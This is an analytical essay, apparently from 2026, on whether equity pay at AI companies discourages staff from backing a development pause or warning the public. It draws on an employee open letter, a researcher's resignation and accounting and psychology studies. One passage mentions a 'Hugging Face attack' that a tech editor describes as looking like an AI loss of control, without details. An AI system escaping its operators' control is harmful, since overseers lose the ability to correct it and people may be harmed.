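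The signatories' published comments show that they could sign without agreeing on much. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because a plan would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

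The statement's vagueness was partly deliberate. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised the wording for letting people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to the race, thought the statement was "still softpedaling". A blunter statement would have been more informative but had fewer signatures, so both can be right.

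The letter is weak evidence about the effect of equity. One name barely changes the chance of a pause, so signing has a tiny expected cost. Most signatories were also agreeing with their employers. Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic had called on the major companies in June to consider a coordinated pause, and OpenAI responded to the letter by saying the world might one day need to pace AI, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. An employee could even have signed to protect her equity, since a coordinated slowdown would cost her less than a pause by her company alone.

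Signing took a little more independence at Meta and Google. Meta declined to comment on the letter and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but 62 Meta employees and 191 Google employees had signed by the first evening. Across all the companies, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. That is a large share for a statement that chief executives were willing to sign, though some may have withheld their names because they disliked publicity.

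### Organising after the Hugging Face attack

Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had begun meeting before Coxon resigned in September. According to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times and based on interviews with a dozen employees, they gathered after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the companies were building AI too quickly. Six of those interviewed said that after Coxon's post, some staff urged their top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards, a much stronger demand than the one in the July letter.

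Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff on 10 September. The group began as an informal project to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety ...". Mishkin wrote that people at AI companies might be asking whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

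Staying is also better financially, because employees keep their unvested equity, and someone who stays for the money can easily believe she is staying for the leverage. But employees do have leverage while they stay. The 2023 letter worked because the people who signed it still worked at OpenAI and could threaten to resign. One sign of which motive is stronger would be whether the members ever use their leverage when it requires a personal sacrifice, for instance by refusing to work on a training run.

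No such refusal has become public, and the New York Times reporters don't say how many people are in the coalition. The companies paused some work in August and September, but OpenAI had announced its August pause before any of this became public, and both companies had security failures to fix.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after four months there and about three years in the industry. On X, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* under his own name six weeks earlier. The day after he resigned, he told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

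Coxon gave up equity that would have paid him well had he waited two more months, though he has not said how large his grant was. His decision counters a common suspicion that AI researchers talk about catastrophe to make their companies' products sound powerful. He gave up less than a colleague with years of unvested equity would have, and less than Kokotajlo was prepared to lose when he refused OpenAI's exit terms.

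Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. If his warning hurt only Anthropic, OpenAI might gain customers and his shares might rise. If it led to laws that slowed the whole industry, they would probably fall. He accused both companies and did not call for either to win, so it seems unlikely that he was promoting his OpenAI stake. OpenAI also still decides when he can sell the shares. However, holding them may have made it easier for him to give up his stake in Anthropic.

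He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but expected competitive pressure to make companies "cut corners". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. A researcher can reach that view after four months without having seen any wrongdoing, but outsiders then have no document or incident to check, only his judgment and the money he gave up.

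Several people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon after he resigned. Evan Hubinger backed him on the evening of the resignation, and Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, did so within days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei, the chief executive, as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei, whose stake was far larger than Coxon's, also published a plan for continuing development. Staff risked very little by agreeing once Amodei had done so, but speaking out in the first hours, as Hubinger did, was harder.

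Two researchers who had left more quietly gave NBC News interviews that week. Joe Benton had led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels had worked on safety at Google DeepMind. Both had moved to METR, a nonprofit, which has no shares to give them. Benton was not protesting and wrote that Anthropic had been great to him. But he said the industry's incentives make it "extremely difficult" even for people who care about the risk to put safety first, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026). Accounts from researchers who did not leave in protest are useful because those researchers have less need to justify their departure.

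### The claim that the episode was staged

Musk wrote the day after the resignation that it looked like a setup, and later called it something like a psychological operation. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, thought the posts and the reactions to them looked choreographed. Neither gave evidence, according to a Forbes account that Infobae cites. Musk owns X, where the thread appeared, and founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic. Ámbito's *Elon Musk criticó las declaraciones del exinvestigador de Anthropic* reports that Coxon replied that he was real and that Musk could have asked xAI's researchers about him if he had not fired them.

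David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI until March, made a more detailed case on the *All-In* podcast. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) gives a French translation of the discussion. Sacks's points were that:

- Coxon's account had been almost empty before the thread;
- the Wall Street Journal published its story minutes before Coxon posted, so somebody must have briefed it in advance;
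- three advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project;
- their organisations receive money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round.

amuseonx, in *Follow the Power*, a newsletter sympathetic to Sacks, adds times and amounts. The Journal's story appeared at 7:46 pm Eastern and the thread at 8:04. A fund associated with Tallinn recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. The newsletter also concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

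There is good evidence that people planned the publicity, but planning does not make the warning insincere. Coxon told CNN that he had drafted the thread with a friend and asked others to repost it so that it might go a little viral. Most people who want the public to hear a warning plan how to publish it, and briefing a newspaper in advance is ordinary practice.

The commercial claim is much weaker, because the critics disagree about who was supposed to profit. The investor Jason Calacanis asked whether Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would burden its competitors. Such rules would also benefit Tallinn's stake in Anthropic. But Sacks called for Anthropic's stock-market listing to be suspended until Coxon's claims had been investigated. With a suspension, Anthropic would have lost the largest share sale in history and Tallinn would have had to wait to sell. A company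 about to list would be taking a strange risk by arranging for its own researcher to call it irresponsible. Coxon himself had given up any share in the gain.

Researchers who resign with public warnings about AI will probably have their motives questioned whenever they leave. Leaving after equity vests looks like cashing out, and leaving before looks to some people like part of a stunt. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that the world was in peril, PC Gamer joked that "maybe his stocks just vested or something". Leaving before vesting is still better evidence of sincerity, because it means giving up money.

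### Comparing staff with large and small stakes

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how AI company staff with and without equity view a pause, or a survey asking staff how much equity they have. The closest thing is a calculation by Andrew Trask, which thezvi reproduces, dividing the number of signatories on the July letter from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | What the equity depends on | Signatories | Employees | Share who signed |
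|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI alone | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | AI alone | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | Mostly other businesses | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Google has the lowest signing rate and Anthropic one of the highest, the reverse of what we would expect if equity by itself stopped people from signing. Equity clearly did not outweigh everything else, but the table does not rule out an effect, because Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, and its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. The Google figure is also unreliable, because its denominator seems to be DeepMind's staff alone, while some of the signatories work elsewhere in Google. The true rate at DeepMind is probably even lower.

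In 2023, 97 percent of staff at OpenAI signed, compared with 4 percent across these three companies in 2026. This gap is weak evidence that staff sign when a letter protects their equity and hold back when it might not, because the circumstances also differed. The 2023 letter came during an emergency, when colleagues were calling one another at night and everyone's job was in doubt. The 2026 letter was a statement to the government that many employees may never have read.

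Resignations are even harder to interpret, because they don't reveal how many colleagues, if any, agreed with those who left but stayed for the money. Coxon and Kokotajlo show that a stake does not silence everyone. But people who resign over safety tend to be unusually worried about it, so what they gave up is a poor guide to what a typical employee would give up.

Better tests are possible. Most of the 867 people who signed the July letter by name on the first day have public career histories, so a researcher could compare signing rates between Anthropic staff who joined in 2023, when options were cheap, and those who joined in 2026. However, early staff may also have joined because they cared more about safety, which would make the result harder to interpret. Vesting dates would give a clearer test, because reaching a cliff changes how much equity an employee would lose by leaving but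 should not change her opinions. If people who resign over safety mostly do so in the weeks after a vesting date, equity is delaying them. Anthropic still has a cliff and OpenAI reportedly does not, so the companies could also learn something by comparing when their new recruits leave.

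## What other industries show about stock pay and speaking up

Accounting researchers have tested whether equity keeps employees in other industries quiet. Listed companies publish how many options they grant, and shareholder lawsuits show which ones allegedly misled investors, so researchers can compare hundreds of firms. Most of this work is about fraud, which is illegal and hidden, and an employee who finds it usually knows that it is wrong. Whether to pause AI development is still an open question that depends on judgments about a risk nobody has measured, so the findings apply only partly.

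### Option grants at companies that misreported

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied option grants to staff below the top executives at companies accused of misstating their accounts. They took the cases from shareholder class actions filed between 1996 and 2011. Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches, puts the sample at 784 cases from 663 companies. The control group was every other company in the same pay database. Posner (2016), who summarised the paper for the law firm Cooley, gives these averages:

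| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Accused companies before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies after its discovery | 1.67% |
| During the misreporting, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| During the misreporting, where no employee did | 2.44% |

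The companies whose staff stayed quiet had granted 78 percent more options than the companies with a whistleblower. Call and colleagues conclude that managers use options to give employees a reason to keep silent. Companies usually misreport to raise their share price, which makes those options more valuable.

Other factors could explain the differences between these averages. Almost two-thirds of the gap between accused and control companies existed before the misreporting began. Fast-growing companies tend to pay heavily in options, and they may also be more tempted to overstate their results. Size could explain part of the whistleblower gap, because a large company usually grants options on a smaller share of its stock and has more people who might notice a fraud. The last two rows are both below the 2.49 percent average for all accused companies, so they must come from a narrower set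 of cases.

Call and colleagues described their evidence as "circumstantial" because they could not observe why anyone kept quiet. The accounting scholar Richard Sloan agreed in his published discussion of the paper. He found the results intriguing but puzzling in several respects, and wanted further research to rule out other explanations.

Equity could also make staff more willing to report fraud, because stopping it early makes a company worth more in the long run, which benefits long-term owners. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out this argument, but also cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock, which the holder may sell at any time, had the opposite effect. The argument and the finding are compatible if the effect depends on when holders can sell. Someone who can sell next month benefits if bad news comes out after the sale,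 while someone who must hold for years will probably still own the shares when it does. Deferred pay for executives relies on the same idea.

How well the option study applies to a pause depends on how much one employee can change. Suppose someone with a $10 million stake reports a fraud, her report has an 80 percent chance of exposing it, and exposure lowers the share price by 20 percent. By the earlier formula, her expected loss is $1.6 million, while signing an open letter about a pause would cost her about $3,000. Options could therefore silence many witnesses to fraud and still have almost no effect on who signs a letter. The fraud witness is more comparable to a lead evaluator whose report could stop a training run, since the evaluator's expected loss was $1.2 million.

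Another difference, though, suggests that equity could discourage speaking up more at AI companies than in fraud cases. An employee who hides fraud risks prosecution, which gives her a reason to speak up. An evaluator who gives a worrying model the benefit of the doubt has probably broken no law, so she lacks that reason.

### Who exposes fraud, and whether cash helps

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case. In 152 cases, someone outside the company's management and board exposed the alleged fraud. Employees accounted for 17 percent of those cases, more than any other group. Auditors accounted for about 10 percent, the SEC for 7 percent and shareholders for 3 percent. When the news came out, the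 share price fell by an average of 20 percent within two days.

Of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud, 10 hid their names. Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

Dyck and colleagues used the False Claims Act to test whether money encourages employees to report fraud. The law gives people who report fraud against the US government 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Three employees in the sample had collected an average of $46.7 million. Health care employees are far more likely to qualify for these rewards because the government pays for much of American health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries.

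The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and the typical number of management layers in each industry. Frivolous shareholder suits were no more common in health care, so the rewards don't seem to have attracted false accusations. But the percentages imply only about 20 health-care cases, of which employees exposed about eight, so a few different outcomes would have changed the result noticeably. The sample also leaves out every fraud that nobody exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew something and kept quiet.

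The paper also includes a small test of equity. Dyck and colleagues asked whether people with money invested in a company are more likely to expose its frauds. The results did not change when they included employees at companies where staff held options worth more than $6,699 on average. They found no sign that options make employees more likely to expose fraud, but they did not test whether options discourage them from doing so. The amounts were also small by the standards of AI companies, since most of Anthropic's staff probably hold more than a hundred times as much.

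Later evidence also favours rewards. Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips. Berger and Lee estimated that the law behind this programme made corporate fraud 12 to 22 percent less likely, according to Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work*. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no effect from the retaliation protections Congress introduced in 2002, though their data ended in 2004.

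*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries. At least 87 percent had a moral motive and 27 percent a financial one, though rewards were rarely available. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker propose paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps 10 to 30 percent.

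Beri and Baker's sample contains only people who spoke up and succeeded, so it offers little evidence about what stops others. Whistleblowers also have a reason to describe their motives as noble, although Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They cite an earlier study of whistleblowers in the drug industry, who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they stood to collect 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. If those answers were honest, a reward may work mostly by letting people afford to do what they already think is right.

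*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article, counts more than fifty federal statutes that protect whistleblowers, some of which also offer a reward. The reward is a share of the penalty for breaking a rule, so a researcher worried about a lawful training run could not collect one.

Even when a company has broken a rule, a whistleblower's reward could be small compared with their equity. California's SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation and offers whistleblowers no reward. If it paid them 30 percent of the fine, they would get at most $300,000 for exposing one violation. Someone with a $10 million stake would lose ten times that if the share price fell 30 percent.

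### Whether broad stock plans change ordinary conduct

In theory, giving equity to every employee should hardly affect how they work. At Anthropic's offer price, someone with a $10 million stake owned about one part in 150,000 of the company. If she did something that added $1 million to its value, her shares would gain less than $7. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because each employee is better off relaxing and letting the others raise the share price.

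Hochberg and Lindsey (2010), in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, found that companies whose ordinary staff had stronger incentives from their options performed better afterwards. The effect was concentrated in companies that had fewer employees, had more room to grow, or granted options widely. The National Center for Employee Ownership, which promotes broad-based plans, reports in *New Study Shows Broad-Based Stock Option Plans Improve Performance* that return on assets rose relative to the industry at companies with broad plans and fell at companies with narrow ones.

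Successful companies may grant more options, so Hochberg and Lindsey used an instrumental variable, an outside influence that changes how many options a company grants but should not otherwise affect its performance. They drew it from the labour markets where companies compete for staff. The method fails if conditions in those markets also affect performance directly, for instance because a company with many skilled workers nearby does better whatever it pays them.

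They suggest the effect comes from cooperation and colleagues monitoring one another. An employee gains almost nothing from her own extra effort, but she gains from working beside hundreds of people who disapprove of slacking. Employees could put the same pressure on a colleague whose warning threatens the value of everyone's shares. Some OpenAI staff reportedly felt such pressure to sign the 2023 letter supporting Altman.

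Pressure to raise the share price can also lead staff to favour short-term results. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western report in *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that companies granting more options to ordinary staff did more "real" earnings management. This means running the business to make results look better for a while, for example by giving customers overly lenient credit or making more goods than the company can sell. They found no such link with changes to accounting judgments, which ordinary staff are less able to influence. The link with real earnings management was stronger in companies with fewer employees and weaker where more of the directors were independent.

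This study shows a correlation, and Holderness and his co-authors caution that extra effort from staff may outweigh the harm. Still, it may be more relevant to a pause than the fraud studies, because the conduct it examines is often legal and nobody has to keep a secret. That conduct consists of many small decisions that each lean towards a good quarter. At an AI company, the equivalents might be decisions about how long to test a model before release, or whether to spend another week on an odd result.

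### Biased judgment by people trying to be fair

Psychologists have also tested whether a stake changes what people believe, as well as what they do. In a well-known 1995 experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of participants read the file of a real Texas lawsuit over a road accident, took the sides of plaintiff and defendant, and tried to agree on a settlement. Each participant also privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and the plaintiffs guessed higher than the defendants. When participants learned their side before reading the file, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards.

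People interpret the same facts differently when they already know which answer would suit them. AI company staff nearly always know this in advance, because they join the company and receive their equity before they see the test results they have to judge.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the largest American accounting firms five cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time and the second 21 percent. The difference was modest, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations narrowly missed statistical significance. But nobody paid the auditors according to their answers, and the consent form had warned them that the study was about bias.

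In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each. Finance and accounting professors had valued the company at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenter their own estimate and earned a bonus if it came close to the professors' figure. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimate by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

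The form of pay made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some advisers got a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped that the client would reward them with more work. The bias appeared again in a third experiment, where every adviser got the same fixed fee. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to someone with a known preference biased people more than money did. They suggest that money is such an obvious motive that people can tell themselves they took a position for the pay, without coming to believe the position.

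If that is right, an AI researcher paid entirely in cash would still tend to see her employer's models as safer than an outsider would. But the experiment is weak evidence that equity has no effect. It had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, and an adviser paid by results earned just 50 cents more for each $1 million the price moved in the client's favour. Stakes of a few dollars can't show what effect $10 million over four years would have.

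The auditors in these studies had professional rules against bias, and people seem unable to correct for bias by trying harder. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for professionals becoming compromised without noticing, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Disclosing a conflict may not help either. In a 2002 article summarised by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that people can't work out how much to discount a conflicted opinion, and that disclosure may even make the adviser more biased. An Anthropic employee who mentions her shares before arguing against a pause has been honest, but her readers still don't know how far to trust the argument.

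Ronald King reported in 2002 that self-serving bias disappeared in an auditing game when players belonged to groups that pressed their members to follow group norms. A safety team that expects its members to report bad results could protect their judgment even while they hold shares, but pressure to conform would add to the bias in a team that treats such reports as disloyal.

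## Whether equity gives safety-minded staff more or less reason to back a pause

The auditing experiments suggest that loyalty to a client biases people more than pay does. In November 2025, AI safety researchers argued over whether this is true of them, after the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic.

### Scholl's question and Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith had worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that studied the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and he thought a time might come when the company should drop out of the race alone. He was therefore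 likely to support even a unilateral pause, which would devalue the shares he was about to be offered.

Adam Scholl asked in the comments why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking shares in his employer. Scholl wrote that someone who evaluates Claude's character should make sure he won't "personally stand to lose huge sums of money" if he finds that further training is unsafe. He thought that people with influence over risk assessment should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies too, but he considered the conflict from holding their own employer's shares much worse, because staff have far more influence over the value of those shares. He had already argued in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* that roughly everyone whose job is to sound the alarm at an AI company could lose a fortune by doing it.

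Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real. He replied that equity could distort how staff judge a risk and could also leave them wanting something other than what is best for the world. He thought both problems were worst among leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. Refusing equity would remove much of the conflict, although an employee on a cash salary also has a reason not to annoy her employer.

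He decided to take the equity for now. Some of his reasons were charitable, and he thought that many people who share his values should be glad that Anthropic's staff had not refused their shares. Others were personal, such as security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and the cost of raising children. He acknowledged giving weight to both. He planned to live so that he would still be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares fell, and to reconsider if his influence grew or the situation changed.

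Carlsmith also doubted that safety staff should refuse equity as a general rule. If they refused it and got nothing in its place, they would earn much less than the engineers who make models more capable. Researchers who care about both safety and money would then have a reason to take the engineering jobs. The rule might protect the judgment of the people who stayed in safety work but reduce their number.

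The weakness of his plan is that giving up equity later is likely to cost more than refusing it at the start. Anthropic's last funding round before he wrote valued it at $183 billion. A year later, the listing valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The value of each share grew less, because the company had issued new shares in between, but it still grew several-fold. An employee who plans to give up her shares once her decisions become important will probably be giving up much more money by then, and she will have had time to get used to owning it.

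### Whether friends and workplace matter more than shares

Drake Thomas, the Anthropic safety employee who later offered to burn his equity for a better chance of survival, joined the exchange and said that his shares hardly affected his decisions. He had considered giving up all of them, mainly so that outsiders could point to one employee who was plainly free of this bias, but he didn't expect it to improve his judgment much. He thought he was influenced far more by his social circle, a stable high-status job, the fear of saying something wrong or hurtful, and the appeal of being on the inside. He guessed that deciding to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views on AI at least ten times as much as equity does.

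Thomas's evidence varies in quality. He said that when he argues inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money, he does not notice his equity weighing on him and may never have thought about it. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Experimental work by Moore and colleagues supports this reply, since the advisers they studied greatly underestimated their own bias. Thomas accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt him on this point, and said that was why he had offered other evidence.

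He also argued that if his equity steered his actions, he would have put more work into reducing his taxes. This is decent evidence that he does not consciously pursue wealth. But tax planning takes hours of dull work, and someone who neglects it could still, without effort, assume that a strange test result has an innocent explanation.

His best evidence is his pledge of half his equity to charity, which cost him money, although he kept the other half and Anthropic's match made the offer unusually generous. Someone can also sincerely want to give money away and still overestimate the safety of the company that money depends on. He adds that colleagues with similar aims will fund the same causes whatever he does, but this concerns his charitable motive, not his personal one.

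Although his introspection is weak evidence, the auditing experiments support his conclusion. So does Jacob Coxon's account of his former colleagues at Anthropic, which did not mention money. He wrote in a thread, translated into Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

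Even if friends and colleagues are the larger influence, equity may still change a decision. Suppose an evaluator should recommend stopping a training run if she thinks the chance of a serious problem is above 10 percent, and an unbiased reading of the evidence would put it at 12 percent. Her colleagues' optimism lowers her estimate to 10.4 percent, and her shares lower it further to 9.9 percent. The shares cause less than a quarter of her bias, but she would have recommended stopping without them. If her colleagues had lowered her estimate to 8 percent, the shares would not have changed her recommendation.

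Thomas thought equity was an odd place to start when other biases were so much larger. One commenter drew the opposite lesson from the comparison with friends. If colleagues compromise a person's judgment more than equity does, he wrote, she should refuse the equity and also plan explicitly for her colleagues' influence. A company can remove a financial stake by changing a contract, but it has no comparable way to change whom its staff socialize with.

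Equity and social pressure are also hard to separate, because colleagues own shares too. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, a forum essay about who will fund AI safety, predicts that Anthropic staff will converge in their giving because they share information, friends and a financial interest in the company. It accepts that some will dissent, much as employees of drug companies donate to groups that criticise the industry. The shares also affect who stays. According to the Turkish report *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (TRT Haber, 2026), Andrew Benson, the head of the share marketplace Hill, told CNN that Anthropic's rise had "definitely" kept people from leaving because they knew what it would cost them. He described turnover as very low, though the report gives no figure.

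Thomas's argument may be correct about one employee's choice but still show little about how equity affects the whole staff. If he alone gave up his shares, he would still work among thousands of shareholders, and his views might hardly change. But if nobody at Anthropic held shares, the company might have employed different people with different opinions.

### When owning shares makes a warning more convincing

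Economists call an action a costly signal when it convinces others because someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to accept the loss. A commenter in the same exchange applied the idea to equity, suggesting that someone who calls for more safety against her own financial interest may be more credible than someone with nothing to lose.

Owning shares can make an employee less likely to warn the public but make her warnings more credible. Suppose listeners think it equally likely that an employee believes her company's model is dangerous and that she does not. Without shares, she would warn the public 60 percent of the time if she believed it, and 20 percent of the time if she did not, perhaps for attention. After hearing a warning, listeners should be 75 percent sure that she is sincere. Now suppose she owns $10 million of shares, and the fear of losing money reduces those rates to 30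 and 2 percent. Listeners who hear a warning should then be 94 percent sure.

The percentages are invented, but the trade-off does not depend on their exact values. In the example, equity makes each warning more convincing but halves the number of sincere ones. The public also learns less from silence, because worried employees are more likely to keep quiet. So equity helps the case for a pause only if the added credibility outweighs the drop in the number of warnings.

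Coxon is the best-known case of someone giving up money to warn about AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* argued that warnings become harder to dismiss each time someone gives up real money to make one. Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Anthony Ha, an editor at TechCrunch, thought Coxon differed from executives who talk about the same risks because he had given up his job for his opinion, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). In each account, Coxon is credible because of what he gave up. An employee who warns the public and keeps her shares has so far given up nothing, and she will lose money only if people act on the warning.

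The commenter thought the signal would work best inside a company, where everyone knows what a pause would cost. An employee there can tell her colleagues that it would hurt her equity as well as theirs but is still right. A researcher with no shares would be asking them to accept a loss she would not bear herself.

Nobody has tested this, and there are reasons to expect a modest effect. Colleagues' stakes differ enormously. Benson said that a junior employee who joined Anthropic in 2023 or 2024 had probably gained much more than a senior one who joined in 2026. If a safety lead with $2 million of shares asks an engineer with $50 million to accept a 30 percent fall in their value, she stands to lose $600,000 and he stands to lose $15 million. Colleagues may also put more trust in someone who holds no shares.

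Another argument is that owners gain influence they can use for safety, but this depends on whether their shares carry votes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that her equity had important voting rights, so selling it or giving it all away could affect how the company was governed. That is a good reason for a safety-minded founder to keep her shares, but it barely applies to other staff, because a company owned by the co-founders now holds just over half of Anthropic's votes on most matters.

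### Why outsiders may hear a sales pitch

The commenter who argued for costly signals did not think they worked on the public. He wrote that outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, and that many respond to warnings of extinction by saying such talk is good for business. He thought an employee who wants to persuade the public would do better to be as visibly free of conflicts of interest as possible.

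Press commentary in 2026 supports him. An April column in the Straits Times, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". It cited research going back to the 1940s which found that people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially with sceptical audiences. If so, a company can benefit from an admission that seems to go against its interest. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight in June.

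After Coxon resigned, Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argued that a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product. Serazio (2026) wrote in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology, and that nothing seems more powerful than one that could end civilisation. He counted Coxon's warning as part of the pitch, "intentional or not". Investors did not seem alarmed. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, called the prospect of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish", meaning good for share prices.

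If listeners believe warnings raise the company's share price, owning shares can make an employee's warning less credible. Suppose they think a shareholder who sees no danger would still warn half as often as one who does. After hearing a warning, they should be only 67 percent sure she means it, compared with 75 percent for the employee without shares.

But the marketing explanation fits some statements much better than others. Saying that AI could kill everyone may make a company's product sound powerful, but the company would lose customers if it followed a call to stop building its next product for a year. Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon's warning from inside Anthropic, also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to The Next Web. That is poor marketing for a company about to list. Sean O'Kane,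 another TechCrunch editor, similarly said the Hugging Face attack looked more like a loss of control than a display of strength.

A shareholder is most credible when she asks her own company to stop and least credible when she gives a general warning. A call for a coordinated slowdown falls in between, since some people suspect the leading companies would profit from one.

Public disbelief can also make a company less willing to pause. Karnofsky, who was already working at Anthropic but speaking only for himself, told Rob Wiblin that in an unclear case his own decision would depend on what a halt could achieve, and that he would want to know whether other companies and governments would take the announcement seriously or laugh at the "hypesters" and carry on. If the public has learned to treat shareholders' warnings as marketing, dismissal is more likely, and stopping alone looks less useful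 even to an executive willing to accept the losses.

### How the answer changes with the role and the pause

The table gives a rough judgment of how equity affects a safety-minded employee's willingness to back a pause and whether it makes her more convincing. Nobody has measured these effects.

| Holder | Pause of weeks by one company | Pause of a year by one company | Coordinated slowdown | More convincing with a stake? |
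|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher | Almost no effect | Moderately against | Weakly against | Slightly, to colleagues |
| Risk evaluator | Weakly against | Strongly against | Weakly against | No |
| Executive | Almost no effect | Moderately against | Weakly against | Only if the company actually pauses |
| Former employee with vested shares | Almost no effect | Weakly against | Weakly against | Yes, if she gave up other equity to leave |

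An ordinary researcher loses little on average by asking for a pause, about $3,000 in the earlier example of an open letter. Her stake matters more once a long unilateral pause has begun. Her shares might lose a third to a half of their value, her colleagues would be pressing the leadership to restart, and rivals would be offering the staff jobs. If she favours the pause, she might not join her colleagues, but her stake gives her a reason not to speak against them.

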